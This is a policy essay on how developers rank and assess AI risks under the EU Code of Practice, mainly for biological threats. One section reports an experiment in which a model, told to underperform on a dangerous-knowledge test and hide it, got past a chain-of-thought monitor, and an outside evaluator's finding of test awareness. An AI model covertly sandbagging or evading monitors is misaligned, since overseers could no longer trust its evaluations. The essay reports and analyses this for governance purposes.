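A developer that sincerely wants to test for the most important risks first has plenty of catalogues to start from. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by a large group of scientists, was updated in 2026 and covers threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from an earlier synthesis of 74 frameworks, which together listed 1,725 risks.

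However, the categories overlap. The survey had one category for people who use AI to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks and another for AI with dangerous capabilities, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a model that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. How a catalogue divides risks affects their ranking. If it splits biological weapons into five entries, each may look less urgent than a single entry for fraud.

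Nobody knows the probabilities either. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. After three rounds, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and say biases may have inflated them. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, especially since even the least worrying risks stayed above 5% in a scenario with "pragmatic" safety measures.

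The order also depends on whether a developer ranks risks by average severity or by chance of catastrophe, and on whether it assumes pragmatic measures are in place. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tied on average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but competition had a lower estimated chance of catastrophe, at 16.6%. With pragmatic measures, that chance fell to 7%, below the 12% for environmental harm.

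Harms also differ in kind, so a developer that wants a single ranking has to compare deaths with money, and both with things like the loss of free elections. The survey counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as catastrophic, which works out to $100,000 per death. The same calculation for SB 53 gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, 200 times as much. Neither document presents its figures as an exchange rate, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds may not be equivalent. But anyone who ranks a deadly risk against an expensive one needs some such rate.

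### Two sensible rules that disagree

Even a developer that knew all the probabilities and could express every harm in euros would need a rule for combining them. One option is to rank by expected harm:

expected harm = probability × damage

Another rule is to rank risks by their worst plausible harm, which is the damage from the worst outcome that is likely enough to take seriously. The table applies both rules to two risks, using numbers invented for illustration.

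| | AI-assisted fraud | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening in a year | 50% | 0.1% |
| Damage if it happens | €400 million | €100 billion |
| Expected harm per year | €200 million | €100 million |
| Worst plausible harm | €400 million | €100 billion |

Expected harm puts fraud first, at twice the figure for the pandemic. Worst plausible harm puts the pandemic first, by a factor of 250.

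Published guidance supports more than one way to rank risks. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to weight impact by likelihood. The EU Code invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, which seems to favour attention to the worst case. The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk, but doesn't give a formula for combining the two to rank risks.

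I think the case for ranking risks by their worst outcome is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because society can compensate victims of fraud and learn from the experience. But both rules depend on unknown probabilities. In the example, fraud and the pandemic have equal expected harm when the chance of a pandemic is 0.2%. If the true chance is 0.3%, ranking by expected harm also puts the pandemic first, and no evaluation available today could reliably distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%. The worst-outcome rule requires a judgment about probability too, because somebody has to decide which outcomes are plausible. A developer that ignores anything with less than a 0.2% chance would drop the pandemic from its list.

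### Who does the ranking

People also disagree about which harms matter most. Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most, from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8% of the experts choosing that category, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each category about 12.5%, so the experts agreed only a little. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity. One reason for the difference may be that experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, but could vote for any risk.

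The public may see the risks differently again. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which groups of stakeholders differed significantly in the risks they identified and how they rated them. The paper itself is about generative AI in the media, where lay people had put political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism among the five most severe of 50 harms. The lists of harms were different, so this ranking isn't directly comparable with the experts', but I doubt that many developers test for sensationalism.

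To score how far a policy would reduce a harm, Barnett and colleagues also had to weight the harm's severity (0.65) against the number of people affected (0.35), and they wrote that analysts could choose other weights according to their own values. A developer makes a similar choice when it ranks risks, though it may never write the weights down. Public consultation could at least show whose priorities the ranking reflects. The Code lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information about a risk, but doesn't require a developer to use them.

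### Which risks do large companies acknowledge?

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which risks companies choose to discuss when nobody gives them a list. The study covered 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value in December 2025, and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model searched for passages where a company acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and human reviewers checked each company's result.

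Of the top 100, 32 didn't acknowledge any AI risks. An estimated 62% of the top 1,000 didn't either, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. The following table shows how many of the top 100 acknowledged each of several risks.

| Risk | Companies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 |
| Fraud and scams | 29 |
| Loss of privacy | 26 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4 |
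| AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals or values) | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 0 |
| Competition between developers | 0 |

There was no clear correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (Spearman's rho = −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, which the EU Code names as a possible cause of loss of control.

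The other eleven may still be doing something about misalignment. The study measured what companies acknowledge in public, which may be more or less than they do in private. It left out model cards, the documents that accompany individual models, where a developer might well discuss dangerous capabilities. It also covered only listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample. A company that mentions bias in its annual report may not have tested for it. Seventy-one of the top 100 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was for.

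The results suggest how companies use their discretion. Firms were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their industry vulnerable to it. Each extra point on a five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in that likelihood. But firms were no more likely to acknowledge a risk that experts considered them responsible for addressing. Saeri and colleagues think that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to other people. If so, a compulsory list is most useful for the risks they neglect. None of the 100 companies mentioned one such risk, concentration of power, and the EU Code leaves it to the developer's judgement.

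## How much does a duty to assess risk leave to the developer's judgement?

Biological risk is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, so the engineer with six weeks for testing can't skip it. The company must also keep this risk "acceptable". Six of the numbered measures in the Code's safety chapter cover the steps from imagining an attack to making a decision about release.

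| Measure | What the Code settles | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Scenarios | Each risk needs scenarios | Which attackers and weapons to consider, how many scenarios to write and in how much detail |
| 3.2 Evaluations | Tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended | Which tests to run, and what harmless task stands in for the harmful one |
| 3.3 Risk modelling | The analysis must build on the scenarios | Which steps lead to harm, and how they combine |
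| 3.4 Estimation | The estimate must cover probability and severity | Whether to use words or numbers, and how to get from a test score to a probability |
| 4.1 Acceptance | Biological risk needs measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is and what counts as acceptable |
| 4.2 Decision | The developer may proceed only if it has found the risk acceptable | What to restrict or add if it hasn't |

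### From a scenario to an estimate

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that calls for "appropriate" scenarios, in an "appropriate" number and at an "appropriate" level of detail. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues list some of the options for a scenario. The attacker might be a novice with a basic science education, someone with a master's degree, a team of experts with a laboratory, or a state. The weapon might be a known pathogen or a new one.

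According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the company wrote three scenarios for its lower biological tier, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It has shown the details to selected outsiders but withholds them from the public because they could help an attacker.

The choice of scenario affects the tests. Under the Code, testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. A company that imagines only a lone novice therefore has a lower minimum to meet than one that imagines a team of experts, although both must also use state-of-the-art techniques.

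For the tests under Measure 3.2, the Code gives 20 working days as an example of a suitable minimum in most cases, which would leave the engineer ten days for everything else. Since nobody can test a real biological attack, the developer has to guess which part is hardest for the attacker and test something similar. OpenAI hypothesizes that learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for novices, so its tests for the lower tier mostly require the model to work out why an experiment failed. A developer who thought obtaining materials was harder might choose different tests.

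Risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, means working out how the harm could come about. Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets through every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. But some stages have several routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining the material by one route. With three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is:

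1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The estimated risk is then 2.7 times as high, although the AI model and its test scores are the same. Treating such a stage as a single obstacle will understate the risk.

Under Measure 3.4, the developer then gives an estimate, which may be a word such as "moderate". Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical minimum threshold for biology and concluded that the evidence was too limited. They assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm from each. Using a word may therefore be more honest than giving a number here, but a regulator who reads "moderate" in two companies' reports can't tell whether the companies mean the same thing by it.

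### Tiers, margins and acceptance

The Code requires developers to define tiers of biological risk in terms of what the model can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its tiers on capability, accessibility and possible consequences together. It rates protein design as a moderate risk on its own, but a higher one when the user can also get the designs synthesised. The Code allows developers to add such factors but does not require them to.

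The largest companies' lower tiers for biology are worded similarly but set different tests. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compare, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people "with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI asks whether it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model much more useful than the tools of 2021, but no more useful than chatbots already on the market, could reach OpenAI's tier but not a tier that used today's tools as the baseline.

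The Code requires tiers to be measurable, but nobody can measure "significantly" without first choosing a test and a score. OpenAI's higher tier, for example, covers models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new biological threat. In one of the tests for this tier, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. A perfect prediction scores 1, OpenAI's threshold is 0.60, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI called the threshold difficult to set and relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Anyone with the data can check the model's score, but the threshold is a judgement about how much skill at an indirect task should cause alarm.

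The safety margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests and failures of safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. If a company's limit on a virology quiz is 60%, it could stop at 50% or at 58% and call either margin appropriate.

Finally, the developer must justify how its tiers keep each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable. The Code's glossary has no entry for "acceptable", and it defines acceptance criteria only as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may "only proceed" if the risks are acceptable, but the developer writes the criteria for deciding whether they are.

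### Are the definitions circular?

The word "appropriate" appears in four of the six measures. Samwald and colleagues define it through two other terms:

- "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.
- "Best practice" means the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best ones at the time.
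- "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

Suppose every large developer considers a multiple-choice virology quiz the best available test. The quiz is then best practice, and a state-of-the-art test has to be better than it. If the developers had agreed on a laboratory study instead, a state-of-the-art test would have to be better than that study. So the developers' shared opinion sets the level that a state-of-the-art method must exceed.

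The definitions aren't strictly circular, because they depend on facts outside the glossary. A university group that publishes a better test advances the forefront of research, even if every company dislikes the test. The words "suitable and necessary" also let the AI Office argue against a method that the whole industry accepts but that doesn't work. The Office and a company could still disagree about where the forefront is, unless somebody keeps a register of state-of-the-art methods, as some experts have proposed.

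The reasoning is much closer to circular in Measure 4.1, which requires "appropriate" risk tiers. Tiers are appropriate if they suit the purpose of risk assessment, and the glossary's definition of risk assessment includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The developer uses its tiers to make that decision. A company with very cautious tiers and one with very lax tiers could both argue that theirs suit the purpose, and the AI Office would need its own view of acceptable risk to contradict either.

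The Code also requires evaluations, risk modelling and estimation to be "at least state-of-the-art", while scenarios, tiers and margins need only be "appropriate". An introductory recital says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, which narrows the difference. But it is hard to see what the state of the art would be in deciding how much pandemic risk people should accept.

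### What the Code does fix

Most of the firm requirements concern evidence. The developer must finish its framework, including the tiers, at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office a report containing:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
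- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks.

The developer must also be able to explain why it chose its method. It must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless it searches early and finds none, or the model is similar to one already judged safe.

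If a model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of trials, five random samples have only about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one. The samples are more useful for checking how a company scores ordinary answers, and choosing them at random stops the company from sending only flattering ones.

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, welcomed the Code for turning the Act's high-level requirements into "concrete standards". *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions and found that they gave detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but too little guidance on carrying it out. Both descriptions fit the Code's treatment of biological risk, because it sets concrete requirements for records but is vague about results.

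### Why regulators can't compare biological evaluations

By October 2026 the Code had been in use for over a year, and a group of experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity examined how it was working for biological risks. Their report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, concludes that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate these risks. It finds that this discretion causes three problems for the AI Office.

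Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the Office can't easily compare their results. Evaluations have also focused on the standard public version of a model and covered other versions less consistently, such as those in trusted access programmes, which typically give vetted users fewer restrictions. The Office can see little of how companies monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk, before or after release.

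The report makes nine recommendations and names five priorities:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at misuse;
- link each capability threshold to named responses;
- report in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks.

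Linking thresholds to specific responses would make Measure 4.2 much easier to check. The Code already calls for a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, but a company can describe "enhanced protections" without committing to any particular safeguard.

Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A standard format would also be of limited help if the underlying tests still measured different things. The Office has begun to commission its own tests. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations as part of a consortium that includes GovAI.

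Safeguards present a similar problem. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. This matters more as models reach the companies' lower tiers, because the case for releasing them then depends heavily on the safeguards.

### Counting refusals as successes

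GPT-6 Astra's results show how much can depend on a scoring rule. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a model may fail a biology question because it doesn't know the answer or because it refuses to give it. OpenAI therefore reports two scores, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes. The second is a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

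| Test for OpenAI's lower biological tier | Threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The rule for counting refusals changes the outcome of the third test. The test had 60 questions, which implies 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. The model is well below the threshold if refusals count as failures and well above it if they count as successes. SecureBio, which tested the same model for OpenAI, left refused questions out of its calculations. Applying that rule here would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

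When refusals counted as successes, the model exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as having reached the lower tier as a precaution. If refusals had counted as failures, the model would have exceeded two. OpenAI could have made the same decision anyway, but a developer that wanted to avoid extra safeguards would have a reason to count refusals as failures.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, uses this as an example of a value choice that looks like a technical method. OpenAI had to choose between overestimating the model's abilities and missing a dangerous one. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but objects that the system card doesn't identify it as a value choice.

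But better testing could remove much of the problem. For its higher tier, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it hadn't trained to refuse, so it had to guess less about what a refusal meant. The Code requires companies to give their testers access to such versions "as appropriate". A clearer Code could require companies to use them in every biological capability test. Companies would still have to decide how cautious to be when a result was uncertain, but they would have to do so less often.

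### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

Anthropic relies less on fixed scores. Version 3.2 of its safety policy, from April 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, the policy doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed either threshold. The company argues for its conclusion about each model in that model's system card.

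Anthropic has itself criticised the wording. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, it wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed the lower threshold. It also said that, on a very literal reading of the higher threshold, many models already gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. It added that this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the text. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 didn't cross the higher threshold either.

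In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. It already treated an earlier model as having reached the lower one, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). If many models met the literal wording in April, the November judgement presumably relied on a less literal reading or on new wording. That may well be sensible, since a threshold that nearly every model crosses is useless, but outsiders then need to know how Anthropic interprets its threshold as well as what its tests found.

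The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Suppose successive models score 20, 25 and 30 on a test with a threshold of 60, and the next one scores 70. It would have been correct to judge the first three models below the threshold, but there would have been no warning of the jump. Trials with novices can't determine whether a model has reached the higher threshold, because that threshold is mainly about helping experts.

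To address this problem, the Code says a company's safety margin must allow for later improvements, and the company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Both requirements depend on forecasts, which are least reliable when progress is uneven.

### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Biological tests also rely on the model trying to do well. One way to check this is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that this check had become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra.

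In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, but it detected nearly all of those made by the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

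OpenAI released the model anyway, in September 2026, and gave several reasons. The worst results came from experiments in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In other tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions. OpenAI regards this underlying good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It also extended its monitoring to all external use of the model with tools.

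These reasons are serious, but the one about good behaviour is weaker than it looks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found in its own tests that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how well the model was aligned. A company that can't fully trust a model's behaviour in tests needs monitoring more, but in this case monitoring had also become harder to rely on.

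OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it didn't state the limit. Martino Lena sees this as a decision that more evaluators or better science won't automatically settle. That seems right for the decision to release, but a stated limit would at least let the AI Office check whether the next model exceeded it.

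### How much testing is enough?

The engineer also has to decide when to stop testing. EU law has a principle for this, proportionality, which requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply it to model evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

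An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as informative. Balancing then means weighing the information against the burden, which includes money, computing time, staff and intrusion into the company's business.

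Mougan and colleagues compare three published tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up, and CyberGym covers the most flaws but appears to cost the most. For each test, neither of the others provides as much information at as low a cost, so all three pass the test of necessity. Choosing between them requires what Mougan and colleagues call a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

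They suggest starting with cheap tests. A model that clearly fails an easy task is unlikely to succeed at a realistic one, so the company can stop there. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the company moves on to harder, more expensive tests until it is confident enough in its estimate. For biology, the engineer might start with a quiz and run a laboratory study only if the model passed.

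This is a sensible way to use six weeks if the model's failure is genuine. GPT-6 Astra could underperform on a multiple-choice test without detection when told to. No one has shown that it does this in biological tests without being told to, but a company that stops after the model fails one quick test needs some reason to believe that the result reflects the model's ability.

Proportionality can also mean asking less of small firms. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of an evaluation against the developer's size and capacity, and the Code allows smaller firms simpler compliance. But a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small firm makes it, and Mougan and colleagues also give considerable weight to precaution, which favours testing until the risk estimate is reliable enough. How far a regulator should spare a small firm is still partly a political question.

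### What clearer drafting could settle

Many of the gaps in the duty to assess biological risk are fairly easy to describe, and better wording could close them. Others involve a choice between competing aims. The two kinds of gap often occur together, as the table shows.

| A clearer text could require | Somebody would still have to choose |
|---|---|
| Tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse | Whether it is worse to miss a dangerous ability or to restrict a harmless model |
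| One baseline for measuring how much a model helps | How much extra help to a would-be attacker is tolerable |
| Named safeguards for each tier | Whether the benefits of release justify the remaining risk |
| A published limit on the loss of monitoring | Where the limit should be |

Even the scope of the duty is unclear in places. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk cover specialised biological models such as ESM3, which works with proteins. They think covering such models would be desirable, but the Act's wording is ambiguous. Legislators could resolve the ambiguity in a sentence, but they would first have to decide how much to regulate biological research tools.

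Drafters can decide who makes the choices in the right-hand column, but someone has to make them. California's legislature chose the casualty figure in its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers there don't have to. The EU Code leaves the corresponding decision about biological risk to each company, subject to review by the AI Office.

Martino Lena proposes a middle course for the next revision of the Code. The AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's development where companies have to make value judgements, and each company would record what it decided at each point and on what principles. Companies would keep their discretion, but the Office could see, for example, that one developer counts refusals as successes and another counts them as failures, and could ask the second to explain why.

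## Why are there no settled methods for evaluating these risks?

A clearer Code could make every developer run the same biology test, but a shared test is only useful if its results have something to do with real attacks. Suppose the engineer's new model scores 70% on a virology quiz. Five assumptions lie between that score and the claim that releasing the model would make a biological attack more likely:

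1. The quiz measures knowledge of virology, and not just skill at multiple-choice exams.
2. The model could not have scored much higher with better prompts, tools or training.
3. The questions resemble the problems that people meet in a laboratory.
4. The model behaves in the test as it would with a real user.
5. Somebody would use the model for an attack, overcome the other obstacles and do more harm than they could have done without it.

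Any of the assumptions behind an evaluation can be false, and the resulting errors run in different directions. A quiz that rewards exam technique makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while weak prompting makes it look safer. A safety margin is hard to choose because nobody knows how large the total error is.

### Do tests measure what their names suggest?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. "Safety" and "bias" in a language model are hard to measure for much the same reason.

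Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers. Almost all the papers had a weakness somewhere:

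- 78% defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to measure.
- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

A test's questions can make its results misleading even when the subject is clear. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score won't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

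Leaving out a score's uncertainty matters most when the score is close to a threshold. OpenAI's 60-question biology test has a threshold of 80%. If a model can answer 80% of such questions, chance variation would usually put its score anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

The review has limits. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also covered conference papers up to 2024 but left out the tests that companies build for themselves.

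Another way to check construct validity is to see whether tests with the same label agree. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently.

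The clearest example was BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A company could therefore improve a model's reasoning, see its BBQ accuracy rise and report progress on bias. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. An engineer would learn little from that result about whether a model treats job applicants with foreign-sounding names unfairly.

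Two bias benchmarks may agree only weakly because they measure different and equally legitimate aspects of bias, so weak agreement doesn't prove that either one is bad. But a regulator who reads that a model "passed a bias evaluation" can't tell which aspect the company tested.

### Few measures reach as far as the harm

A valid measure can still be only indirectly connected to harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the similarly titled review of benchmarks, collected 791 measures from 257 papers. Each measure was meant to show whether an AI system respected one of the 11 principles that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had found in ethics guidelines. The researchers then traced each measure to a hazard (a condition that could lead to harm) and to the harm itself.

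For example, a bank might compare how often its system approves loans for men and for women. The measure is the difference between the two approval rates, and the criterion might be that they should be equal. The hazard is that approvals are distributed unevenly, and the harm is that some people can't get a loan they should have had.

About 90% of the measures concerned just four principles: fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. Most examined the model (57%) or its output (43%), while only 25% examined how people interact with the output (some measures fell into more than one group). Measures that examine only the model or its output don't cover much of what determines the harm. For example, if the bank's staff overrule the system whenever it rejects a woman, the approval rates in the test won't match the loans that people receive.

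Rismani and colleagues also found little guidance on which results should lead a developer to change a design or withhold a system. Their main search ended in August 2023, so it largely predates tests of today's general-purpose models. Their finding suggests that the lack of thresholds is an older problem that recent dangerous-capability tests share.

### Counting questions against the Code

Even good tests won't help if they measure the wrong things. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in popular benchmarks concern the capabilities and propensities that the Code tells developers to consider. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as making up facts.

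The team checked which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documents. It chose five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was high (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities).

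The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which of its four compulsory risks, so the researchers decided that themselves. The last column of the table covers the questions on the abilities most central to each risk.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642, on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
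| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17, on knowledge of these threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31, on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5, on acting autonomously |

No question at all tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

These risks are tested less than the percentages suggest, even where the percentages are low. The 88.2% for manipulation consists mostly of questions about hallucination and bias, and many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions that a model might answer wrongly. The 3,396 questions for weapons include 1,857 on a general tendency to use abilities harmfully and 1,353 on lawlessness. Nearly all the coverage of loss of control comes from 813 questions on misalignment, most of which test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy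 exams.

### Is counting questions fair?

Counting questions gives each one equal weight, which favours long exams over careful tests. OpenAI's 60-question test of troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge would make up 0.03% of the Bench-2-CoP collection, yet OpenAI used it to help decide whether GPT-6 Astra needed extra safeguards. A realistic hacking exercise that takes a model several hours might count as a single question.

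Prandi and colleagues partly corrected for differences in benchmark length by also averaging the percentages across the six benchmarks, which stops the largest one from dominating. Hallucination still came first, accounting for an average of 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions. But averaging doesn't weight questions by quality.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. The researchers left out a SecureBio test that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported using. They also left out coding benchmarks, and acknowledged that companies commission confidential evaluations from outside specialists. A survey of general exams was likely to find few questions about weapons. The researchers are still right in their more modest conclusion that these public benchmarks can't, on their own, show that a developer has assessed the risks in the Code.

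Dedicated tests already existed, such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench for biology, and Cybench and BountyBench for hacking. Others have appeared or come into wider use since, including the biology tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, the "cyber ranges" that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to imitate real networks, and BioTIER.

A developer in late 2026 can find plenty of tests for biology and hacking, though for biology the more pressing question is what a high score means. Loss of control is harder to test for, partly because there are no past cases to model a test on.

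### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' test scores with what people could do in practice. By mid-2025 the best models outperformed experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. If those scores reflected practical help, novices with access to the models should have done much better in a laboratory than those without it.

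The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

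The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

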